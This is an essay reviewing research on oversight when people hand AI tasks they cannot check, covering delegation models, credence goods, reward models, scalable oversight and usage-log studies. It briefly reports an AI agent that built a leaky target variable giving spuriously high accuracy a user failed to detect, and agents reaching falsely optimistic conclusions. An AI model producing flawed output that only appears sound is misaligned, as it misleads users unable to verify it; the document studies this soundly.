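# Oversight when people give AI the tasks they cannot check themselves

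## What it means to be unable to check an answer

Human oversight of an AI system depends on someone being able to tell when its output is wrong. In everyday use, that is usually the person who asked. But people often turn to AI because they lack the knowledge to do a task themselves, which can also leave them unable to judge the answer. They may then act on a bad one. The same problem can affect how AI is developed and controlled, because developers train models partly on people's judgements of answers, and many plans for controlling advanced systems assume that people can keep supervising models that know more than they do.

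*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer with little background in data science who was asked to build a statistical model predicting which employees would leave a company. The designer sent two prompts to an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps of a task on its own) and got back a complete notebook of code, results and commentary. The data did not record who had left, so the agent constructed a stand-in for leaving from the same measurements it then used to predict leaving. High accuracy was therefore close to guaranteed and had nothing to do with who actually left, but the designer did not notice the problem.

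The arithmetic in such a notebook can be flawless. But *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that even a correctly produced output can fail to support the conclusion somebody draws from it. Other users can run into the same problem as the designer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn that data-analysis agents can reach falsely optimistic conclusions that users find hard to detect.

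### Doing, earning a living, checking

It is easy to confuse four facts about a person and a task: whether the person could do the task unaided, whether they do such work for a living, whether they can check the result, and whether they do check it. Checking an output means finding out whether it is correct or good enough by any method, including reading it closely, running a test, looking up a source or asking a colleague.

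A person may be able to check work they could not have done. A home cook who could never have invented a recipe can make the dish and taste it. A patient, however, can neither work out the right dose of a blood thinner nor tell from the number alone whether a dose is safe. People notice less often that work they could do themselves may be hard to check. A historian who could have written an essay on the causes of a war may need longer to trace forty claims in someone else's essay than to write their own.

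A person's occupation is a poor guide to whether they can check an AI's answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of sessions with the company's coding agent, describes a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner at Rust. It describes an accountant who has never used Python, but who knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spots the case it mishandles, as an expert at that task. Checking depends on this task-relevant expertise, and a job title reveals only some of it. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) mentions a small-business owner who uses AI to review a contract. Among small-business owners, one who has signed forty leases may review the next quite competently, but one who has never seen an indemnity clause will not.

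Some people can check an answer but don't. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, describes users who accepted plausible output without evaluating it thoroughly and recognised the lapse only afterwards. Using a wrong output that a check would have exposed is over-reliance, which a reminder or a little more time might cure. Neither would have helped the designer, who did try to check the work by asking the agent, in the second of the two prompts, whether it met all the requirements. That was a reasonable question about completeness, but it didn't expose the flaw. Checking without the ability to judge the answer may well be worse than not checking, because it reassures the user.

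Ability to check comes in degrees and can be measured by the detection rate, *d*, which is the probability that a user notices an error when there is one. If a fraction *e* of outputs are wrong, then *e*(1 − *d*) of all outputs are undetected errors. Suppose a model errs 10% of the time and its users catch 90% of the errors. Then 1% of its outputs are undetected errors. If a better model errs only 5% of the time, but its errors are subtler and users catch only 60% of them, then 2% of its outputs are undetected errors. The numbers are invented, but they show that users can accept more wrong outputs even when a model makes half as many errors.

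### When checking costs less than doing

A hard Sudoku might take half an hour to solve and half a minute to check. When the gap is that wide, even a very unreliable assistant is useful. Suppose that each AI attempt takes almost no time and is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a check takes time *c* and never errs. A user who keeps asking until an answer passes needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and therefore spends an average of *c*/*p* on checking. Delegation is worthwhile if that is less than *w*, the time the work would take without AI. With an assistant that is right one time in ten, the Sudoku takes about five minutes of checking, compared with thirty minutes of solving. This is why *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) can call generative AI notoriously unreliable and still find it acceptable wherever verifying is far easier than generating.

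This reasoning depends mostly on the assumption that the check never errs. If *p* stays at one in ten, and the check passes every correct answer and catches nine in ten wrong ones, then ten correct answers and nine wrong ones pass for every hundred attempts. Because repeated asking selects for any answer that passes, right or wrong, nearly half of the answers the user accepts are wrong, even though the check sounds like a good one.

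Tasks differ greatly in how the effort of checking an answer, *c*, compares with the effort of producing it, *w*. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples across the range. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking another person's data-processing code can take about as much as writing it. Other answers are harder to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a programmer with a thorough set of tests can run them against any candidate solution in moments. Somebody has to write those tests, which requires knowing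 what could go wrong.

One of the essay's examples seems to overstate what a layperson can check. According to the essay, a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that photographs load, but can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely, which is also part of whether it works. Like the designer's notebook, many tasks have some parts that anyone can inspect and others that few people can.

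A reader can't check most of a legal opinion just by looking at it. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, argues that any estimate of what a model saves must include the time and people needed to verify its output. A lawyer might still come out ahead. For a client without legal training, checking costs roughly what a lawyer would charge to read the document, which is a good part of the expense the client hoped to avoid. *Caveat Lector* concludes that the risks are highest for the users who stand to benefit most, those with no legal training. Even lawyers may disagree over whether a strange argument in the output is fabricated or novel.

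Forecasts are hard to check for a different reason. A user has nothing to compare a forecast with until the outcome is known, and even then one outcome is weak evidence, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with a dry afternoon. Checking whether events that a source gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time takes many forecasts from that source, which someone making a single decision does not have.

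### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Economists met this problem well before AI, in the market for repairs and medical treatment. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs again after a repair knows the problem is gone but not whether the car needed the new part on the bill.

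AI outputs fall into all of these classes. A logo is close to a search good, since the client can look at it. A recipe is an experience good. The dose, the contract and the designer's model are credence goods. The owner may go years without a dispute that tests the contract, and a company could use a worthless model of staff departures for a long time before anyone compared its predictions with actual departures.

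Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer as well as the good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem at all. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons operated needlessly on patients who can't tell, but it does not prove that they do, because doctors' families may also differ from other people in health and habits.

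The economic models assume a seller, such as a surgeon, who knows what the customer needs and may profit by hiding it. The analogy fits only part of the AI market. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to language models as a service whose quality or quantity buyers struggle to verify, and finds that providers have both the opportunity and a significant incentive to exploit this. But when an agent hands over a flawed notebook, there may be no party who is better informed than the user.

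### How ratings become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. People then compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they think is better. Their choices are called preference data, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. These people may be paid raters or ordinary users clicking on a thumbs-up. Their choices record which answer seemed better to them, and the procedure is the same whether or not they could tell which one was better.

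People are too slow to rate every output produced in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The most common kind gives each answer *x* a score *r*(*x*) and calculates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developer fits the scores to the preference data and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. The score is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. If raters cannot tell two answers apart, the answers will get similar scores even when only one is correct.

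Developers can train a model on human ratings, but when a program can check the output, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, they can also reward the model for passing. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes as a rule of thumb that the ease of training a model for a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is right, training relies most on human opinion for the tasks that are hardest to check, including some on which human opinion is least informed.

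Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, and to keep working as models improve. A second model might criticise the answer, two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or the overseer might split a large question into pieces small enough to assess. Much of the hope for these methods comes from the fact that a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. Finding a security hole in a long program is hard, but confirming it is often quick once somebody points to the line and explains the attack. Nobody can point to the absence of holes in the same way, so a critic's failure to report any is weaker evidence than a specific objection. Researchers test these methods through sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do about some subject, and experts then grade the result.

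### Three strengths of one claim

"People use AI for work they cannot check" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest reading of the claim is that some people give AI tasks they cannot check. One well-documented case would establish this, provided that the user chose the task and could not have told a sound answer from a flawed one. The designer's case meets only the second condition, because the researchers assigned the task. Still, few people who have watched a friend ask a chatbot about a rash would dispute that such use exists.

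A stronger reading is that such use is growing. To support it, a researcher would have to measure users' ability to check answers in the same way on at least two dates, and say whether the growth is in the number of such tasks or in their share of all use. If total use doubles and the mix stays constant, the number doubles but the share doesn't change. Anthropic made a consistent comparison over seven months and found that writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to about 20% of sessions with its coding agent. That is the right design, but it tracked the type of task rather than users' ability to check the answers, and some of the people analysing data were presumably good at it.

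The strongest reading is that AI use concentrates on tasks people cannot check. Testing this requires a baseline, which is the share of such tasks among all those the same people would face without AI, including tasks they would have paid a professional to do or dropped. Suppose users cannot check 30% of the tasks they bring to AI. If the baseline is also 30%, their AI use is not concentrated on such tasks. If the baseline is 10%, such tasks are three times as common in their AI use, and the claim holds.

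The closest published figures measure job boundaries and stakes, not whether people can check the answers they get. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) reports that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concern tasks historically associated with another occupation. Anthropic relays a Stanford group's finding that over half of the conversations it examined with Claude, Anthropic's model, involved consequential tasks. Neither figure comes with a baseline from before chatbots, when shopkeepers, for example, already wrote their own advertisements.

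Records of AI use cannot supply that baseline, because they contain only the tasks people brought to AI. A diary study might supply it by sampling from everything a group of people had to get done in a week, with or without AI, and then testing whether each person could tell a good result from a bad one. The group would preferably include people who do not yet use AI, because using it changes which tasks people take on. For example, someone who now reviews a contract with AI might otherwise have signed it unread.

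## Why people hand over tasks they cannot check, and why they hold back

Someone who would otherwise sign a contract unread has little to lose by asking an AI to review it, since they would have missed any bad clause the AI misses. A lawyer who would otherwise read the contract closely has more to lose. Whether to delegate a task, or decisions within it, to an AI therefore depends on what the person would do without AI, as well as on how reliable the AI is and how well the person can check its work.

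### What delegating is worth

A simple model puts these considerations together. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right, *V* the value of a right answer to the user, and *L* the loss from using a wrong one. As before, *d* is the probability that the user notices an error. Checking costs *c*, whether or not it turns anything up. A user who finds an error throws the answer away and does what they would have done without AI, which is worth *U*. That may be the value of doing the task themselves, less the effort it takes, or zero if they would simply give up. The expected value of delegating is then

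*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*dU* − *c*

The first term covers right answers, the second undetected errors, and the third errors that the user catches. Delegating is worthwhile if the total is greater than *U*. The formula assumes that users never reject a right answer and that asking takes no time, effort or money.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer is worth 100, and using a wrong one loses 100. The table compares an expert with a novice who can't do the task at all. The numbers are all illustrative.

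| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cost of checking (*c*) | 10 | 5 |
| Value of the fallback (*U*) | 50 | 0 |
| Value of delegating | 74 | 57 |
| Gain over the fallback | 24 | 57 |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all answers | 4% | 18% |

The four terms are 80 − 4 + 8 − 10 for the expert and 80 − 18 + 0 − 5 for the novice. The novice gains more than twice as much as the expert from delegating, despite accepting more than four times as many wrong answers.

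The reason is that the novice has no fallback. A novice who caught just as few errors but could do the task alone for a value of 50 would gain only 8 from delegating. Being unable to check an answer makes delegation less attractive, but people who cannot check the answer often cannot do the task either, which makes delegation more attractive. In this example, the second effect is much larger.

People who have no other way to do a task may also hand it to AI despite considerable unease. In a study by Ma and colleagues, the participant least comfortable with delegating, a designer, said during the task, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The designer handed in a notebook that was 63% complete and rated their confidence in it at 1 out of 5. However, the researchers had set the task, and someone working at home could have dropped it.

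If using a wrong answer costs 500 instead of 100, delegating is worth −15 to the novice, who should decline, and only 8 to the expert, who still comes out ahead. A novice who wrongly believes that the AI is right 95% of the time would value delegating at 67.5 and go ahead. The novice's decision changes at a *p* of about 83%, so even a small overestimate would be enough to cause this mistake. Few people could tell from ordinary use whether an AI was right 80% or 85% of the time.

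### When checking does not pay

A user can also delegate without checking. Checking is worth (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* + *U*) − *c*, because the user avoids the loss and recovers the fallback each time they catch an error. At the original stakes, the novice gives up 5 to check and gains only 2. The novice would do better to accept every answer, which raises the value of delegating from 57 to 60 and the share of undetected errors from 18% to 20%. Users who seem careless may therefore have a sensible reason not to check, which is that they are bad at it.

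The expert's check is worth 14 more than it costs. But if the AI improves to being right 95% of the time, the same check is worth only 6 and still costs 10, so the expert stops checking too. Undetected errors then rise from 4% to 5% of answers, even though the AI makes a quarter as many mistakes. The expert is better off because the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors, but the expert's employer or client may not be if they bear most of the losses from those errors.

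Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a general version of this conflict. A worker chooses whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, and the employer weighs failures more heavily against the worker's effort than the worker does. The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. Workers switch abruptly between these, so two who are almost equally good at checking can behave quite differently. Workers who are bad at checking may delegate more than their employer would want, even when they judge their own interests correctly. If they overestimate the AI's accuracy, they delegate even more.

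Two of the results are less intuitive. A more accurate AI can widen the range of workers whose output gets worse, because more weak checkers choose to delegate. Making a worker slightly better at checking can also lower the quality of their output, if they improve enough to start delegating but not enough to do it safely.

As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, counting a case as a success only if the clinician matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. Their figures imply 17 successes for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI alone, and 15 for the clinician with the AI. With the AI, the clinician took about 117 seconds per case instead of 173. They calculate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, which is close to the invented novice's rate. But the estimate depends on the difference between 14 and 15 successes, so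 a single case could have changed it completely. It shows how someone might measure *d* in a workplace, but it is little evidence of how well clinicians check.

### What software engineers hand over

These models leave out whether people want to do the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences about AI agents, cites earlier frameworks in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine what people will hand over. Risk corresponds roughly to *L* and trust to the user's estimate of *p*. Difficulty affects several of the terms. Motivation could be included in *U*, since a person who enjoys a task gets more out of doing it themselves.

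Engineers' accounts of their own choices include all four considerations. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about their use of Claude (*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents favoured tasks for which, as one put it, "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They readily handed over boring tasks and throwaway code, where a mistake would do little harm. They tended to keep design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. One engineer seldom used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand.

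They also handed over work they knew little about if it seemed simple. One engineer, who didn't know Git (a tool for tracking changes to code) or Linux very well, said that Claude covered for this inexperience. The model can explain that choice, because a poor fallback and a high *p* make up for a low detection rate. The weak point is the judgement that the task is simple, since somebody who knows little about an area may not recognise its hard problems.

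Another engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. The engineer had likewise started by asking Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, rather than Python, which they knew. In the model's terms, they started where their fallback was worst, which was also where they were least able to judge the result.

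Their colleagues disagreed about whether this was wise. Some used Claude mainly for work at the edges of their expertise, to save time, while others preferred to use it for work they knew well because they could verify the output. A security engineer described one proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have, with a flaw that took experience to see.

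Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. The alternative was to leave that work undone, so *U* was zero or close to it. Respondents may still have been able to do the work and check it themselves. Much of it was tedious work, such as documentation, that an engineer could do but would never get round to.

More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, although respondents used Claude in about 59% of their work on average. Anthropic notes that some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no verification at all, and others to mean light oversight. On either reading, most of these engineers thought that most of their work still needed their attention, as the model predicts for experts whose checks are worth the effort.

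The model's match with the interviews is limited evidence for it, because a formula with six quantities can accommodate almost any reason for delegating. A better test would measure the quantities for a set of tasks and then see whether the formula predicts which ones people hand over. The respondents also build the product they were assessing, their answers were not anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Newer AI models have long since overtaken the ones available to them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

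The engineers said that what they would delegate changes with newer models, and records of their coding sessions suggest that it was already changing. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21 per session, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Code design and planning, which the engineers said they mostly kept for themselves, rose from 1% to 10% of use. The drop in messages doesn't necessarily mean less checking, since an engineer can read the finished code without typing anything.

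Several engineers worried that their skills would fade. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervision, which requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. One engineer worried less about being unable to do the work than about being unable to use AI safely for it. Some practised without AI to stay sharp. Others thought the lost skills were unimportant or easy to recover. The study recorded these opinions but did not test anyone's skills, so it can't show who was right.

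If skills do fade, the process could reinforce itself under this model, because the expert could have more reason to use the AI even while becoming worse at supervising it. Suppose the expert's detection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and the value of doing the task alone drops from 50 to 30. Undetected errors rise from 4% to 10%, and the value of delegating falls from 74 to 63. But the gain from delegating rises from 24 to 33, because working alone has lost more value than delegating has.

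### Guessing how often the AI is right

All of this assumes that users know *p*, which is hard to learn for those who can't check. A user who takes every undetected error for a success will think the AI is right in a fraction *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of cases. If the AI's true accuracy is 80%, the expert in the example, who has a detection rate of 0.8, will put it at 84%, and the novice will put it at 98%. Ordinary experience could therefore lead the novice to overestimate the AI enough to delegate at high stakes, even without any particular enthusiasm for AI.

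A user who cannot check an AI's work on a task might do better to judge the AI on tasks they can check and generalise from there. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, show one way this can go wrong. They gave 414 multiple-choice maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and the average person 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT would do. They expected it to struggle with problems people find hard, though this expectation was only about half as strong as when they predicted a human's performance. They also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised it more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

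A second experiment tested whether practice corrects this. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a black box. This mistake did fairly little harm, since using the AI for everything gives an average success rate of 66%, against 72% for the best policy and about 50% for using only humans.

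Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They paired real answers that were equally useless but not equally silly, and showed each parent only one answer from a pair. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice about where to install one, or about brands of baby food. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the sillier ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the silly mistakes put people off a useful tool. For tasks that people cannot check, too much trust seems to be the greater danger. If users judge an AI by how silly its mistakes look, they will trust one that makes only plausible mistakes more than they should.

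Trust also carries over between unrelated tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied, and each had ten items. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's accuracy. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

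Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. Participants thought they were dealing with one system, and good performance on one task is some evidence of good performance on another. That evidence happened to be misleading here because the researchers had fixed the accuracies in advance. How participants learned within a task is harder to justify, because they moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. People delegated more when they believed the assistant was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves.

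Participants who delegated maths problems or worked with the simulated assistant found out after every decision whether it had turned out well. People who use AI for something they can't check usually don't get this feedback. A user who has seen an AI fix their grammar well may therefore trust its answer to a question about medication, and never find out whether that trust was justified.

### Delegating too much and too little

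People misjudge how much time AI saves them, as well as how accurate it is. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. The difference between groups who worked with and without a chatbot was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the easier tasks, people using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer, largely because writing or pasting in a prompt takes time.

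Given a free choice, participants nevertheless used the chatbot for 47% of tasks, while a separate group had predicted that they would use it for 33%. Using AI also made people more likely to choose it again. Those who had to complete two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Almost anyone could do and check these tasks, and little depended on the results, so the studies don't directly test what people do with harder work. They do show that people use AI even when they can easily do the task themselves. Saving or losing a few seconds would hardly matter to someone who couldn't do the task at all.

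In other experiments, people delegated too little. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which some AI systems were good and others were "lemons", economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. The 330 participants judged loan applications, images of skin lesions and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each of 30 decisions, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten AI systems to answer for them. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the group.

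Participants who saw no information about the systems' quality delegated too little when lemons (low-quality systems) were rare and too much when they were common. They learned after every decision whether it had been correct, yet their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. Other groups saw an accuracy score for each system, which exposed two-thirds of the lemons. These participants delegated about as often as those without scores but chose better systems, and they earned more unless lemons dominated the market. The participants' task was easier than buying a credence good, whose quality stays hidden even after use.

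One group of 30 people could identify the good system with certainty. They knew it was right 90% of the time, and Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Yet the group delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. They may have overrated themselves, distrusted the AI despite what they knew, or preferred to decide for themselves, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) find support for the first explanation in a fact-checking experiment, where people gave AI predictions too little weight mainly because they overestimated their own judgement, and less because they underestimated the AI.

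In the model, people who overrate their ability to do a task would be less inclined to delegate it, because doing it themselves seems a better option than it is, but people who overrate their ability to check the result would delegate more readily. People who know they can't do the task at all have no confidence in their own work to hold them back.

Experts seem to hold back more than novices. In *Role of Human Expertise in Influencing Human-AI Delegation and Task Performance* (2025), Zhao had 162 people manage an investment portfolio, with the option of delegating to an AI. Novices delegated more, which helped them when the environment was fairly predictable, because the AI performed well and experts used it too little. When the environment was highly uncertain, the AI was less reliable and novices lost more by depending on it. *Experts, Novices, and AI* (Zhao and Gao, 2025) reports the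 same pattern in a portfolio experiment, possibly the same one, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

Reluctance to delegate protected the experts in Zhao's experiment when the AI was unreliable, much as catching some of its bad recommendations would have, but they did not have to spot any particular one. Their reluctance also cost them money when the AI was good.

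## What usage logs show about the tasks people bring

In most of the delegation experiments, researchers chose the tasks, so we learn little from them about what people choose to bring to AI. AI companies have records of real use, and several have published studies of these logs. To protect users' privacy, they usually have a model read and label the conversations. The model can classify a message as bookkeeping, or estimate from its wording that the user is a beginner, but it can't observe whether the user would have noticed a mistake in the answer. The studies therefore rely on proxies, mainly whether a task belongs to an occupation other than the user's and whether the user could have done it alone.

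### Work from other occupations

Chin and Richmond, whose 16.8% figure appeared earlier, analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. The users had stated their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a version for organisations. The study covers eight occupation groups, including engineering, design, legal and sales. For each message, a model picked the closest match among the work activities in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. The study classed activities common to most occupation groups, such as writing emails, as generic. It classed any other activity as the user's own work if O*NET links that activity, or a very similar one, to the user's occupation. If O*NET does not, the study classed the activity as another occupation's work.

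By this method, 61.5% of messages were generic, 21.8% concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8% concerned another. Excluding generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation. That share ranged from 28% to 77% across the eight groups and was highest among customer-experience workers, followed by designers at 75%. The large generic share fits with *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an analysis of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace assistant, in which writing was the most common use.

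These results depend on how one assigns activities to occupations. Under the main method, no group devoted more than 30% of its messages to other occupations' tasks. For some comparisons, Chin and Richmond instead assigned each activity to the single occupation it most resembles, which puts designers at 35.2%. Both methods used the same messages, so the difference presumably comes from activities that several occupations share. For example, the second method counts creating marketing materials as marketing work, though many designers would consider it part of their job.

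Much of the work that crosses occupations is also fairly easy to check, at least in part. The most common marketing task among people outside marketing is developing promotional material, which accounts for a quarter of their marketing-related messages. A salesperson who asks for a flyer can see whether it looks good and has the right prices. Troubleshooting software is among the three most common engineering tasks in every other group, and a user can often tell whether the program works again. Financial calculations, which are equally widespread, are harder to check for someone who doesn't know which costs to include. Workers also asked ChatGPT to explain regulations, where a wrong answer may look correct.

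People in small workspaces crossed occupational lines slightly more often. Among users in the middle half by message volume, the share was 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. That is plausible, but the gap is small and the heaviest users showed no steady trend. The comparison also doesn't adjust for occupation or industry, and people in small firms have always had to do a wider range of tasks.

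If AI does stand in for a missing specialist, the user may also have no one to review its work. The same can happen in a larger firm when people stop asking their colleagues. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey about what AI has made possible for software developers, one respondent welcomed being able to "learn and troubleshoot without bothering my boss or my peers". A colleague might have pointed out that the respondent was asking the wrong question. Chin and Richmond had no data on whether a specialist reviewed the output or whether the user could have done the task without AI.

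Agents may take people further from their usual work than chatbots do. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang et al., 2026) studied 8,000 people who used both Perplexity's AI search engine and its agent. On average across eight fields, 59% of requests to the agent fell outside the user's own field, compared with 50% of searches. The gap was 19 percentage points for people in management and 1 point for those in financial services.

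Unlike Chin and Richmond, Yang and colleagues did not know their users' occupations. They took each user's occupation to be the field the user had searched about most, which could produce part of the gap by itself. If a user's interests are spread evenly over eight fields and the user makes ten searches, one field will probably come up about three times by chance, and the method will treat it as the user's occupation. Only 70% of those searches then fall outside it. About 88% of the user's requests to the agent will fall outside it, because those requests had no influence on which field came top, even though the user asks both products about the same things. The effect is weaker for people with one dominant interest. It also depends on how many of the searches used to infer an occupation were also counted later. That overlap may be only partial, because Yang and colleagues inferred occupations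 from searches that people made before they began using the agent.

The method can also count personal questions as work. It classifies health searches as healthcare, so it counts a programmer's question about a rash as work from another occupation.

In a separate sample, Yang and colleagues found that 23% of requests to the agent involved at least one O*NET task that never came up in the same group's searches. That figure may overstate how much the agent expanded what people attempt, because O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks and many would be missing by chance from a sample of only 5,000 searches. When Yang and colleagues used broader categories of work, the share fell to 5% and then to less than 1%.

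Yang and colleagues suggest that agents help people take on tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". If that were generally true, there would be less reason to worry about people working outside their field. But they don't test this. Their main estimate of the time saved assumes that writing the request and reviewing the result take ten minutes in total, whatever the task. Ten minutes might be enough to look over a simple website, but few people could review an unfamiliar financial model that quickly.

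### Work people could not have done alone

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, tried to measure users' abilities more directly. They sampled about a million conversations from one week of November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and had Claude judge whether each user could have completed the task without it. Claude judged that the user could have in 88% of conversations overall, 82% of those about software development and 96% of those about organising one's personal life. Software development made up about 15% of the sample but, on these figures, about 22% of the conversations in which the user could not have done the task alone.

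Claude had to judge from the conversation alone, and a short, plain question may come from a beginner or from an expert in a hurry. The judgement also depends on how much time one assumes the user has. Many people could learn to write a simple program in a few months with a textbook, but most of them could not do it in a few days. Appel and colleagues checked their new measures against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations. They are confident that the measures point in the right direction but warn against treating them as exact. The finding that people need more help with software than with personal tasks is therefore more reliable than the figure of 88%.

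Claude also judged itself less successful in conversations about software, completing the task in 61% of them, compared with 78% of those about personal organisation. If people fail more often at tasks they could not do alone, they meet more errors where they may be worst at spotting them. But this comparison covers only two kinds of task, which also differ in length and in how much education they require. Newer Claude models would presumably succeed more often at both.

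The success measure can also count a conversation as a success when it contains an error that neither the user nor Claude noticed. If the user notices the error and complains, the same conversation may count as a failure. The measured success rate could therefore be too high for people who are bad at checking, and the true gap between tasks that people can and can't do alone could be wider than 17 points.

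Appel and colleagues also analysed a million requests that reached Claude through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Claude.ai users were more likely than API users to bring tasks they could not have done alone, yet their success rate was higher (67% compared with 49%). Software and personal tasks showed the opposite pattern. Claude.ai users probably succeeded more often partly because they can clarify a request and try again, while the API data contain only single exchanges. Users also choose which tasks to bring, and if they avoid those they expect Claude to fail at, its success rate will be higher than it would be across everything they have to do.

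Finding out whether people are bringing more tasks that they cannot check requires the same measurement at two dates. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) repeats the "could do alone" measure for February 2026, three months after the first sample. Claude judged the February tasks "slightly less possible" for a person without AI than those in the first sample. The change was too large to be due to random sampling alone, but even very small changes can be detected in samples of this size.

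This change is surprising because the tasks seemed to be getting simpler. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. One possible explanation is that people were asking simple factual questions more often, such as sports results or the weather, which they could look up but not work out unaided. If Claude counts such questions as beyond the user, people will appear to be relying on AI for harder tasks even though the answers are easy to check. The arrival of many casual users around that time could also explain the change.

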